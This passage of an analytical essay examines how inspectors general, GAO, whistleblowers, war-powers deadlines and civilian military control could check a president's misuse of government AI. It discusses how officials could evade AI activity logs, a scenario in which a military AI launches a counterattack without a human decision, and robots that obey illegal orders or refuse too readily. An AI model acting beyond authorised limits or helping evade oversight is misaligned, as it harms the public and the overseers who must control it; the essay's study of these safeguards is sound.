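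Cuffari's letter, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Department of Homeland Security obstruction of OIG work* (2026), mostly describes obstruction that didn't involve the formal power. He listed 11 cases in which the department refused access to records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement cut off a database that his office had used for about ten years. Another office wouldn't complete the last formality needed to admit him to a secret intelligence program, even though the agency that owned the information had approved his admission. The department's lawyer wanted more justification for each request and said Cuffari was demanding unlimited access to every system. Cuffari denied this.

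An agency that refuses informally avoids the written explanation that a formal order would require. Cuffari could still complain to Congress, but by then one request for a criminal investigation had been pending for 11 months.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, Trump fired 17 inspectors general, though counts differ slightly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, each got a two-sentence email that mentioned "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their computer and building access. Eight of them sued.

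In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had obviously broken the law by firing eight inspectors general without giving Congress notice or reasons. She still refused to reinstate them because he could give 30 days' notice and fire them again (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025).

The White House had called the inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". Its lawyers made the more serious argument that inspectors general are executive officials and Congress can't restrict the president's constitutional power to dismiss them. Soskin (2025), himself a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported the government in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* and called at-will removal the "overwhelming default rule". There is also a practical case for at-will removal, because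 an official who could read every record and couldn't be fired would be hard to hold accountable.

But the 2022 law lets the president fire an inspector general for any reason, as long as he puts it in writing. *Slaughter* concerned a stricter kind of law that limited the reasons for firing, so it doesn't clearly settle whether Congress can require notice. Reyes had paused the case to wait for the *Slaughter* decision, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment.

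Reyes considered the harm to the eight plaintiffs, for whom 30 more days in office might not mean much. The 30 days' notice is more valuable to Congress, because in that time a committee could call an inspector general to testify and the inspector general's office could finish a report on an AI system.

### Fewer auditors

Trump had removed 22 inspectors general by January 2026, and more than half of their posts were vacant, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *statement on one-year anniversary of mass firings of inspectors general*. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Undoing Accountability*, counts more removals under Trump than under all other presidents combined.

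The offices have also shrunk. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the average office in a Cabinet department had 19 percent fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. From October 2025 to March 2026, these offices issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than they averaged in 2020–2024. A 43-day government shutdown during that period probably explains some of the decline. But the three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest declines in investigative reports. Congress has repeatedly declined to cut the offices' overall funding, but its control of funding hasn't been enough to keep them staffed.

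Some of the replacements may be less independent. In NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, eleven current and former staff members said that certain new inspectors general had promoted the president and his appointees. On a secret AI project, a compliant inspector general could be worse than a vacancy, because Congress might believe a favorable report.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, published a framework for auditing government AI in 2021. It can audit nearly any federal program, but intelligence is the main exception. GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the CIA wouldn't give it enough access. In 1988 the Justice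 Department argued that Congress had left intelligence oversight to the intelligence committees, with no role for GAO. A 2011 directive tells intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO but lets them withhold information about their core work.

Congress hasn't always used the access it had. In 2008 the comptroller general, David Walker, told a Senate hearing that GAO still had office space at the National Security Agency but didn't use it, because nobody in Congress was asking for audits there.

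GAO regularly audits weapons programs and the nuclear laboratories, so it would be in a stronger position if the Pentagon or the Energy Department ran the AI project. The president could weaken that position by designating the project's work as foreign intelligence.

### How a complaint reaches Congress

An analyst at the National Security Agency who learns that officials are using AI to read Americans' messages illegally can report it to the Defense Department's inspector general, because her agency is part of the Pentagon. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, the inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint is credible, then sends it to the agency's head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, she can go to the committees herself,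 but she must first tell the agency's head and follow instructions on protecting secrets.

The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity involving classified information. That definition caused the delay in the best-known case. On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on August 26.

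Maguire had until September 2 to forward it. Instead he consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the president's phone call wasn't an intelligence activity. On September 9 Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The House committee issued a subpoena, newspapers learned the story, and the committees got the complaint on September 25, 23 days late. The House impeached Trump that December, the Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and Trump fired Atkinson in April.

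The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson was willing to say that Maguire was withholding it, and because the opposition controlled a House committee that could issue a subpoena. If a president used a classified model to plan his election campaign, lawyers could again argue that this wasn't an intelligence activity.

The law forbids reprisals against employees who complain. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that the civil service law usurps presidential power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). But many of that law's protections don't cover intelligence employees, and an agency can end an analyst's career by revoking her clearance.

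### Fewer people to notice

The officer who complained about Ukraine hadn't heard the call. According to the complaint, about a dozen White House officials had listened to it, and more than half a dozen officials had described parts of the wider effort to the officer over four months. Some also told the officer that White House staff had moved the record of the call to a computer system meant for much more sensitive secrets.

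An AI system could have transcribed the call, drafted the follow-up messages and arranged the envoys' meetings. Perhaps three aides, all close to the president, would have known about the call. The officer would probably have heard nothing, and Atkinson would have had no complaint to investigate.

Automation may reduce the chance of a whistleblower report by more than the drop in staff alone would. It would probably replace junior employees first, and they owe a president less than his personal advisers do. Many also expect to stay on after he leaves office. The people who remained would be the ones he had chosen and some technicians, but someone who replaces failed chips in a data center doesn't see what the model is doing.

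Developers could train the AI itself to report abuses to the inspector general. But even a careful model would raise many false alarms. If it did a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, the inspector general would get 100 mistaken complaints a day. Officials who controlled the model's standing instructions could also tell it to stop reporting.

### Whether activity logs could replace them

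A more promising reply is that AI could make abuse easier to find, because it can keep a complete record of its work. Officials can agree on something in person and leave no record, but they have to give an AI system instructions, and the system can log each instruction and every file it opens. An inspector general could then search the log for every request that mentioned a senator's name, without waiting for an employee to come forward. The log would also still exist after an election, which might deter an official from giving an unlawful order.

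Auditors can rely on the project's logs only if the officials under audit cannot alter or avoid them. Engineers can give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it, so that changing one entry changes all the later fingerprints. Someone outside the project has to hold a copy of the fingerprints, or the project could hide a change by recalculating them. Even then, officials could run a second copy of the model without logging it. To detect that, auditors would have to compare the logs with the total work the chips had done. If a data center ran at 90 percent of capacity and its logs accounted for only 60 percent of capacity, a third of its work would be missing from the logs.

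The auditors must also be able to read the logs themselves. Cuffari had a legal right to nearly all of his department's records, but the Transportation Security Administration would give his office only extracts from its passenger-screening database, which his staff couldn't verify. Officials could just as easily give auditors selected extracts from an AI log.

The number of entries would be a problem too. Suppose the system does 10 million tasks a day and 10 are unlawful. A screening tool that caught 90 percent of the unlawful tasks and wrongly flagged one lawful task in 1,000 would produce 9 real cases and about 10,000 false alarms a day. A hundred auditors could check them all if each reviewed about 100 a day. The auditors would need their own capable AI model for the screening, preferably one the project hadn't supplied.

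Some abuses would also look lawful in the log. A request to audit 40 charities looks routine to a reader who doesn't know that the president's opponents run most of them. An experienced tax official might notice the connection immediately. A good screening model might also detect it, and could compare the request with thousands of others, but only if someone had instructed it to look for political targets.

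Even with perfect logs, the director of national intelligence could stop the inquiry and the president could fire the inspector general. Congress could still see the logs if it required the project to send a copy directly to the intelligence committees, but committee staff would then have to guard a record of everything the government's most secret AI system had done.

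## Decisions faster than legislatures and courts can deliberate

The intelligence committees can learn from a log only what an AI system has already done. If the system has just disabled another country's air defenses, the committees can hold hearings but can't prevent the attack. There are three ways AI could leave Congress and the courts too little time to deliberate, and each weakens different checks.

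### Three kinds of speed

Some operations finish in seconds or minutes, and cyberattacks are the main example. That is too fast for any check that works by withholding consent, such as an officer who must approve a strike or a rule that the president consult Congress before using force. Their speed doesn't prevent an investigation afterward.

AI capabilities also change within months. Rozenshtein notes that the computing power used to train AI systems has grown four to five times a year since 2010. At that rate, a model trained at the end of a two-year Congress would use 16 to 25 times as much computing power as one trained at the start. Such rapid change weakens checks that depend on written rules or technical knowledge, such as statutes, audits and conditions on funding. An agency may replace a system while Congress is still debating it.

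Finally, a president can carry out a policy across the whole government before anyone can object. Rozenshtein's example is the "Fork in the Road" email of January 2025, which gave federal employees nine days to accept an offer of deferred resignation. The court was fast enough in this case. A judge postponed the deadline on the last day, but six days later he let the offer go ahead because the unions that had sued lacked standing. About 75,000 people accepted.

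If AI applied a new policy in every agency at once, the change could take effect in an afternoon. Such speed mainly defeats objections from inside the government, because an agency's lawyers, managers and inspector general have no time to confer. It can also make a court victory less useful, because a judge can order back pay for dismissed employees but can't easily rebuild an office after its staff have found other jobs.

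### How long the law allows

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending the armed forces into hostilities. If Congress hasn't declared war, the president must report to it within 48 hours of sending them, and must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorizes it or extends the deadline. The president can take another 30 days if the troops need it to withdraw safely.

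Congress also set deadlines for itself. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* describes a fast-track procedure that gives a committee 15 days to report a measure and the full chamber three more to vote. If both chambers use all their time, the process takes 36 days, plus up to 12 more if they have to settle differences.

Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a president who has no time to write a finding approving a covert action must record the decision at once and produce the written finding within 48 hours. The finding can't approve an action that has already happened. Presidents haven't always accepted these rules. When the Senate considered a similar bill after Iran–Contra, the Justice Department called its requirement to notify Congress unconstitutional, according to the National Security Archive's *Draft statement*.

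The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* treats secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which exempts them from the covert action rules. The president would have to sign a finding before the CIA could secretly shut down a foreign power grid, but if Cyber Command did it on proper authority, the defense secretary would only have to notify the armed services and appropriations committees within 48 hours after the operation.

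| Event | Time allowed or taken | Measured from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses a counterattack (scenario) | About 1 second | Foreign probe | Rozenshtein |
| AI completes the counterattack (scenario) | 3 minutes | Foreign probe | Rozenshtein |
| Written finding for an urgent covert action | 48 hours | President's decision | U.S. Code |
| Notice to Congress of a covert action | Before it starts, or later "in a timely fashion" | President's approval | U.S. Code |
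| Notice of a sensitive military cyber operation | 48 hours | The operation | U.S. Code |
| War powers report | 48 hours | Start of hostilities | U.S. Code |
| Fast-track votes in both houses | Up to 36 days, or 48 if the houses differ | Referral to committee | Congressional Research Service |
| Limit on unauthorized hostilities | 60 days, plus up to 30 | War powers report | U.S. Code |
| Briefing on military cyber operations | Every 3 months | Previous briefing | U.S. Code |
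| Supreme Court ruling on the steel seizure | 8 weeks | Seizure | *Youngstown* |
| Supreme Court ruling on emergency tariffs | About 1 year | First tariffs | *Learning Resources* |
| Regular appropriations | 12 months | October 1 | Federal budget statute |

The two Supreme Court cases were quick by ordinary standards. A federal civil case that goes to trial usually takes more than two years. Anthropic waited about six months for its main rulings, even though the courts hurried its lawsuits along.

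A war can continue past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, which is a bigger problem than the limit's length. The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, so the limit fell around the start of May. Congress first backed resolutions against the war in June (Zengerle, *Explainer-Congress has backed Iran war powers resolutions. Now what?*, 2026). The Senate adopted one on June 23, but it lacked the force of law (Outside the Beltway, *Congress Invokes War Powers Resolution on Iran War*, 2026). In July, four House Republicans joined Democrats to pass another (CBS News, *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers*, 2026). The Senate narrowly rejected a further attempt on September 24, nearly seven months into the war (Mascaro, *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war as gas prices upend*, 2026).

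The courts haven't enforced the limit either. During the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, members of Congress sued Bill Clinton to make him comply and lost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*. Congress and the courts had months to act in both wars, so AI is not the only reason this check is weak.

Automation might further weaken the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress hasn't authorized. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration continued air strikes in Libya past 60 days, arguing that they weren't "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. That argument would apply even more strongly to an attack by software, since no American would be near the fighting. A 2023 law partly addresses this by requiring a report within 48 hours of any attack involving the armed forces, but it doesn't require the president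 to stop the attack.

### The counterattack at 3:47 a.m.

Rozenshtein's scenario, in which Cyber Command's AI attacks a foreign military while the president sleeps, shows how little time a fast operation might leave for deliberation. The AI detects a probe of the power grid within 30 milliseconds and calculates a 99.7 percent probability that it is reconnaissance for a future attack. Within another second, it rejects three milder responses, including blocking the intruder, and chooses a counterattack that disrupts the other country's air defenses and power grids. The attack is over by the time a Cyber Command officer hears about it at 3:51, and congressional leaders learn of it later that day from CNN.

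The AI counterattacked without a human decision that night because someone had authorized it to do so earlier, under what Rozenshtein calls "pre-delegated protocols". He doesn't say who wrote them, but existing law suggests how officials might have done it.

In 2018 Congress let the president or defense secretary authorize Cyber Command to respond in foreign cyberspace if they determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace. In 2022 it let the president do the same for any foreign power that attacks the government or critical infrastructure. Both laws require a person to make the determination, but neither sets a date when that determination expires.

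Presidents can also delegate the approval of individual operations. Trump's 2018 National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 let the Pentagon start cyber operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. When the Biden administration reviewed the memorandum, Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, urged the administration to keep the policy. He argued that the military needed "speed and agility" for urgent operations and that delegation helped deter Russia, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*.

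Suppose that in January the president determined that a foreign power was conducting such a campaign. In March the defense secretary approved a plan that let Cyber Command's AI counterattack whenever it estimated at least a 99 percent chance of hostile intent. Engineers installed that threshold in June, and the probe came in October. Officials took six months to make the important decision, and Congress could have intervened at any point if it had known. A 2019 law requires the secretary to tell the armed services committees within 15 days when the president delegates this kind of authority to him or he approves an operational plan under it. The committees might have known about the plan by April, though perhaps not that it let software make the final decision to counterattack.

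They would have had good reason to object. The 2018 law allows only "appropriate and proportional" action, and cutting power to a country hardly seems a proportional response to a probe. The threshold is also less safe than it sounds. If the AI judged 10,000 probes a year with 99.7 percent confidence and was right exactly that often, it would misjudge 30, and each mistake could start an unprovoked attack on a foreign military.

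The Pentagon's public plans are more modest. Its top cyber policy official told a House committee in April that AI would let the military automate cyber work "in lower risk areas" and free people for specialized tasks (Sutton, 2026). Disabling a country's air defenses is among the highest-risk cyber operations.

### Whether speed moves power to the president

Rozenshtein starts from the premise that Congress and the courts need time to act, and the legal deadlines largely support it. But a court can issue a temporary order within a day, and a statute passed years earlier can restrict an operation from the moment it starts.

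His second premise is that AI lets the executive finish acting before anyone can respond. This is convincing for cyberattacks and air combat, but a president trying to entrench himself would mostly need to do slower things. Prosecuting opponents takes months, and everyone knows the date of an election in advance. In these cases, the greater danger is that a policy spreads through every agency before officials can organize against it.

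The third premise is that a finished operation leaves Congress and the courts with little to decide. This depends on whether the operation can be undone. The Treasury can repay money it took illegally, but nobody can recall malware that has spread or guarantee that a foreign government won't retaliate.

Rozenshtein adds that each unchallenged operation sets a precedent for the next. This has some historical support, since Justice Department lawyers often defend a president's use of force by listing earlier times when presidents acted without Congress.

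He concludes that power moves to the executive branch, which seems right for fast military operations, but it is less clear whether it moves to the president. In his own scenario, the people who had written the protocols had the most influence. A president gains from speed only if she controls the instructions given in advance. A merged project would make that easier, because no outside supplier could refuse to build in her instructions.

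### Three replies

Congress can set rules in advance for decisions that happen too fast for a vote. For example, it could forbid automated counterattacks that disable civilian power, or require a new presidential determination every six months. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require its own authorization before the executive deploys highly capable AI, but he notes that the president can veto such a law, interpret it narrowly or classify the information needed to enforce it.

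The cyber laws suggest that Congress may hand authority to the executive even when it has time to deliberate. In 2018 it gave the executive more room to act against four countries, and in 2022 it extended this to any foreign power, in large part because it wanted the government to be able to respond quickly. These may have been the right decisions, given how often foreign hackers attack American networks.

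The law could also require a delay before irreversible acts. In Rozenshtein's scenario, the AI rejected blocking the intruder because the block would work only temporarily, but a temporary block might be all the defenders needed. The AI could block the intruder within a second, and people could spend the next hour deciding whether to retaliate. Even a nuclear launch waits for a human order, though a president might have only minutes to decide.

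The government already requires approval for some cyber operations. In August 2026 Trump created a program that lets private companies attack cybercriminals. Two officials, one chosen by the attorney general and the other by the secretary of homeland security, must approve each set of operations in writing before it begins, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). But *License to Hack*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that autonomous tools could then exceed what the officials approved. The approval would need technical limits to back it up, such as confining the tool to a list of networks.

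Approval can also become a formality. An officer who had to rule on 200 proposed operations in an eight-hour shift would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and if the AI had been right about the last thousand, she would probably stop looking closely. A delay works best if it applies only to a few serious acts. Somebody must choose those acts, and the choice can't depend only on whether engineers can reverse the effects. A foreign radar that has been shut down may be easy to restart, but its owner may have fired missiles while it was off.

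Delay can make a military operation fail. For example, an attack that relies on a flaw in an enemy's software may fail if it waits an hour, because the next update may remove the flaw. That is a good reason to exempt some attacks from the delay in a declared war, but a weaker one in peacetime, when a mistaken attack could start a war.

The third reply is that Congress and the courts could use AI themselves. A committee's AI could read a thousand-page plan overnight and find a clause that lets software choose targets. A judge's AI could check the government's account against the activity logs before a hearing that afternoon. Rozenshtein proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until 1995, and giving courts their own AI experts.

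This would help most with AI capabilities that change within months, because staff could test new versions and redraft rules more often. It would help much less with operations that finish in seconds. AI can speed up the reading, but members still have to persuade one another, and a court has to let both sides answer. Most of the 36 days in the fast-track procedure are for political deliberation. The committee would also need a capable model and the classified plan, and the executive might withhold both.

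### The dispute over pace

The Trump administration argues that the speed of AI progress is a reason not to legislate yet. Scott Kupor, a member of the Super Intelligence Force, told Axios that the worst thing the government could do would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and base rules on it that had unintended consequences. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor thinks rigid legislation could become obsolete instantly. Kupor and other officials prefer outside audits and direct reports to company boards, which they think carry enough legal risk under securities law to rival government oversight.

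Kupor's argument is strongest against laws that depend on technical details. A statute that covered only models above a certain size could, a year later, miss a smaller model that was just as capable. But Congress can let an agency update such definitions, or write a rule that doesn't need them. A ban on searching Americans' messages without a warrant applies to any model, as does a requirement that a named official approve every attack on a foreign power grid. The War Powers Resolution is more than fifty years old, and its main problem is that presidents ignore it, not that weapons have changed. Securities law protects investors, so it would do little about a president who misused a system that worked as its maker had promised.

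In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but doubt that society will change as fast. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

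If they are right, Congress has more time than the pace of new models suggests. A tax agency won't be running on a better model a month after its release, because the agency first has to buy the model, connect it to old databases and retrain the staff. Even so, they say existing institutions need serious reform as well as being an important source of stability, and they criticize people who try to preserve those institutions unchanged.

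The military provides some evidence for their view. Sutton testified that the Pentagon develops and buys technology too slowly, and she wants the department to move "at the speed of innovation, not the speed of bureaucracy". She would have little reason to complain if new AI spread through the government by itself.

But her testimony also suggests that the argument Kapoor and his colleagues make is weakest when applied to a fused project. They are writing about society as a whole, where thousands of hospitals, firms and regulators each decide when to adopt AI. In a fused project, one customer would control both the model and many of the organizations meant to use it, and it could waive its own procedures. Some of those procedures only waste time, but others give a lawyer or an auditor a chance to object. Rozenshtein similarly asks whether the friction in government that presidents complain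 about is "a feature, not a bug".

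## Military custody and civilian control of the armed forces

Officers can slow an order by questioning it before they pass it on. Civilian control requires them to obey elected leaders, but they must also refuse some orders, and an automated military would have fewer people who could refuse.

### Two opposite failures

Civilian control can fail when the military defies elected leaders, either in an open coup or by quietly ignoring instructions. It can also fail when an elected leader uses an obedient military against the constitution, for example by sending troops to shut the legislature. A safeguard against one danger can make the other worse. An army that obeys every order at once will probably never overthrow a president, but it would help a president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election.

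In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the classic account of civilian control, the political scientist Samuel Huntington favored "objective" control, in which civilians leave military matters to professional officers, who in return stay out of politics and serve whoever wins the election. Under "subjective" control, one civilian group, such as a party or a social class, keeps the military obedient by making it share the group's interests. Robots trained to be loyal to one president would be an extreme form of subjective control.

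Peter Feaver, another political scientist, compares officers to employees whose boss can't watch them all the time. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he argues that officers do what civilians want or drag their feet, depending partly on how likely civilians are to notice and punish them. He thinks civilians have "a right to be wrong", so officers should carry out a lawful policy even if they consider it foolish. A president could supervise AI systems much more easily than officers, since his staff could read the systems' logs and retrain them. But troops have also dragged their feet to avoid illegal orders, and a president who eliminated foot-dragging would remove that way of resisting them.

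### Who held the atomic bomb

The United States has debated before whether the military should control a decisive new weapon. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which officers could serve. Many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against it, and President Harry Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a full-time civilian commission instead. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then strengthened the case for military involvement, and Congress added a Military Liaison Committee whose objections could be referred to the president. Truman signed the compromise, the Atomic Energy Act, in August 1946.

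The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took custody of the country's atomic bombs in January 1947. This restrained generals but not the president, because the Atomic Energy Act let him order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it.

In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer custody of atomic weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military. The military argued that the people who would have to use the bombs in a sudden war needed to store and handle them. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, thought the bomb was too different from other weapons to be in military custody. Truman refused the request because, according to Forrestal's diary, he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

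Civilian custody was practical because the nuclear core of an early bomb was a separate piece. The Atomic Energy Commission could keep the cores while the Air Force trained with the rest of the weapon. The Air Force could not carry out a nuclear attack without the commission's cores, and the commission had no bombers. The separation was incomplete, however, because servicemen guarded the storage sites.

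Civilian custody began to erode during the Korean War. In April 1951 Truman transferred nine cores to the Air Force, to be used in the Pacific if he ordered it. Dwight Eisenhower transferred many more weapons, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held the great majority. Lyndon Johnson handed over the last of the finished weapons in 1967. Civilians lost custody mostly for practical reasons, without Congress ever deciding that the scientists of 1946 had been wrong. The stockpile had grown from a few hundred bombs to more than 20,000, Soviet missiles had cut the warning time to minutes, and newer bombs had the core sealed inside.

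In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver uses this history to distinguish assertive from delegative control. Under assertive control, civilians keep the weapons themselves or rely on devices and procedures that make unauthorized use difficult. Under delegative control, they give officers the weapons and more freedom to use them, and trust the officers to obey. The choice is hard because nuclear weapons should always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Assertive control makes unauthorized use less likely, but it also makes the weapons more likely to fail to respond after an attack that kills the president. In the late 1950s Eisenhower secretly gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they couldn't reach him.

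### Locks and launch authority

Members of Congress helped move the country back toward assertive control. In late 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe and found allied planes on alert with American nuclear bombs, in one case with a lone American sentry on guard. Government laboratories had been working on an electronic lock that would keep a bomb from arming until someone entered a code. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The committee could press for the locks because it had access to secret information and could visit the bases.

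Permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons, let the military hold a weapon while somebody else held the code. The armed services adopted them slowly, and the Navy's submarine missiles had none until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years so that nothing would slow a launch, but the Air Force denies this.

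*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) explains that the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and that he can do so from anywhere, using a card that proves his identity. An aide follows him with the briefcase known as the football. Launch officers work in pairs and check that an order is genuine, but they do not judge whether it is wise. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve a first strike, and some other nuclear powers already involve more than one. Polls suggest most Americans are uncomfortable with the current rule.

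### How AI differs from the bomb

The nuclear precedent is therefore much more useful for dealing with a disobedient officer than with a reckless president. It also depends on physical facts that aren't true of AI.

The Atomic Energy Commission could discover a missing bomb core by counting its stock, but an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Advanced chips are a better equivalent of plutonium, because they are scarce and a large data center is hard to hide. But a stolen copy could run on a few servers, so counting chips would reveal a large secret project more reliably than a small one.

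AI also has constant civilian uses. Nuclear power plants run on uranium far less enriched than a bomb needs, so the government could license reactors while guarding the material for weapons. But the same AI model that fixes security flaws in a hospital's software can find them for an attacker. Locking up the best models would therefore deprive hospitals, companies and most of the government of them.

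A civilian custodian would also be more powerful than the Atomic Energy Commission was. The commission couldn't do much with a bomb's nuclear core, but a civilian agency with both the weights and the computers could itself use the AI. Congress could recreate the old division only by giving the weights to one organization and the computers to another, and even that would fail once the weights ran on computers whose operators could copy them.

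Finally, a military AI, unlike a bomb, could advise the person who decides whether to use it. It might tell the president that an attack is coming, recommend a response and carry it out, and it could even advise him on who should control it.

Gibbons adds that a president who launches a missile causes the damage directly, whereas the head of a lab who releases a model may cause it through strangers who later misuse the model. She objects to leaving either decision to one person, so her argument also counts against leaving AI to company executives.

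### A lock for a model

The lock on a nuclear weapon restricts one rare action, arming the weapon. An AI model is in constant use, so a lock on it would have to restrict a few unusual actions, such as copying the weights, retraining the model, changing its standing instructions or connecting it to weapons.

Engineers could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five people, so that unlocking the model would take any three of them. Chip designers could make processors that run only versions of the model digitally signed by two officials. The data center could also limit how much data leaves its network each day. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take 200 days, though someone with access to the building might still carry them out on a drive.

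These measures would make it harder for a rogue commander to take the model. Restraining a president would require keyholders whom he couldn't easily replace and who, unlike launch officers, would judge what he wanted to do with the model. They would also need to judge independently. A second signature would add little if a general and a civilian official both asked the same model whether to approve a request.

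### The duty to refuse

The main restraint on a president who wants to misuse the military has been the people who would have to carry out the orders. American military law punishes service members for disobeying lawful orders. They must presume that an order is lawful, but that presumption doesn't excuse an obvious crime. In 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder even though he said he had been following orders.

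The principle also applies to a president's orders. In 1799 Captain George Little of the Navy seized a Danish ship on instructions from John Adams's administration that went further than the law Congress had passed. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held Little personally liable for damages.

But the duty to refuse illegal orders applies only when an order is obviously criminal. Many orders are only arguably illegal, and an officer who refuses one and turns out to be wrong can go to prison. When six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former intelligence officers, reminded troops in a November 2025 video that they could refuse illegal orders, Trump accused them of sedition.

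Nuclear orders leave even less room for refusal. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that he would have refused to proceed with an illegal order. A senator asked what would have happened next, and Kehler said he didn't know.

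Even so, soldiers have protected governments against both failures of civilian control by refusing to cooperate. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days.

In December 2024, South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that his commander had told him to bring lawmakers out of the building. Cho also testified that he had told the troops on their way there to wait before crossing a bridge. About two and a half hours after Yoon's declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and he complied before morning. Cho and others like him only had to delay long enough for the assembly to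 vote.

One person's refusal is often not enough to stop an order. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced and imprisoned him, and his troops went in under other officers.

### Robots that follow both the law and the president

Forethought describes how a democracy might replace such soldiers and unintentionally make a coup possible. As tension with a rival country rises, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to do soldiers' jobs. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander in chief, and everyone wants them quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't clearly specify which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some situations.

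Even a careful test might not reveal whether a military robot puts the law or the president first, because in nearly all the training examples, obeying the president would also mean obeying the law. Both kinds of robot would behave identically in those cases, and the developers might not find out which they had built until the president's orders conflicted with the law. They could include such conflicts in the training, but somebody would then have to decide, publicly or at least in writing, whom the army obeys.

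Even if robots were instructed to put the law first, they would still need someone to tell them what the law is. In February 2025, Trump issued an order making his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive branch employees. If the robots followed the same rule, a Justice Department memo could lead them to treat almost any order as lawful. A president might also claim, under the Insurrection Act, that a peaceful protest was a rebellion, and the robots would have to decide whether to accept that claim.

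Replacing people with copies of one model would also remove the variety in judgment that makes a refusal likely. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, each with a 10 percent chance of stopping it. If they decide independently, the order has about a 35 percent chance of getting through. Ten copies of a model would tend to respond the same way, so if the model had a 10 percent chance of refusing, the order would have close to a 90 percent chance of getting through. The president's staff could also try different wordings on a private copy until one worked, whereas testing generals that way would risk one of them telling Congress.

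The same uniformity could make robots safer than people. If developers could reliably train a model to refuse orders to arrest legislators, every copy would refuse. The president couldn't find a more willing officer, as China's leaders did when Xu refused, and would have to get the model changed. But a model could also refuse too readily. If robots declined to fight whenever the legality of a war was in doubt, the people who wrote their rules would be making decisions that belong to elected leaders. Forethought expects developers to have trouble specifying the right behavior even if they want to.

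### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

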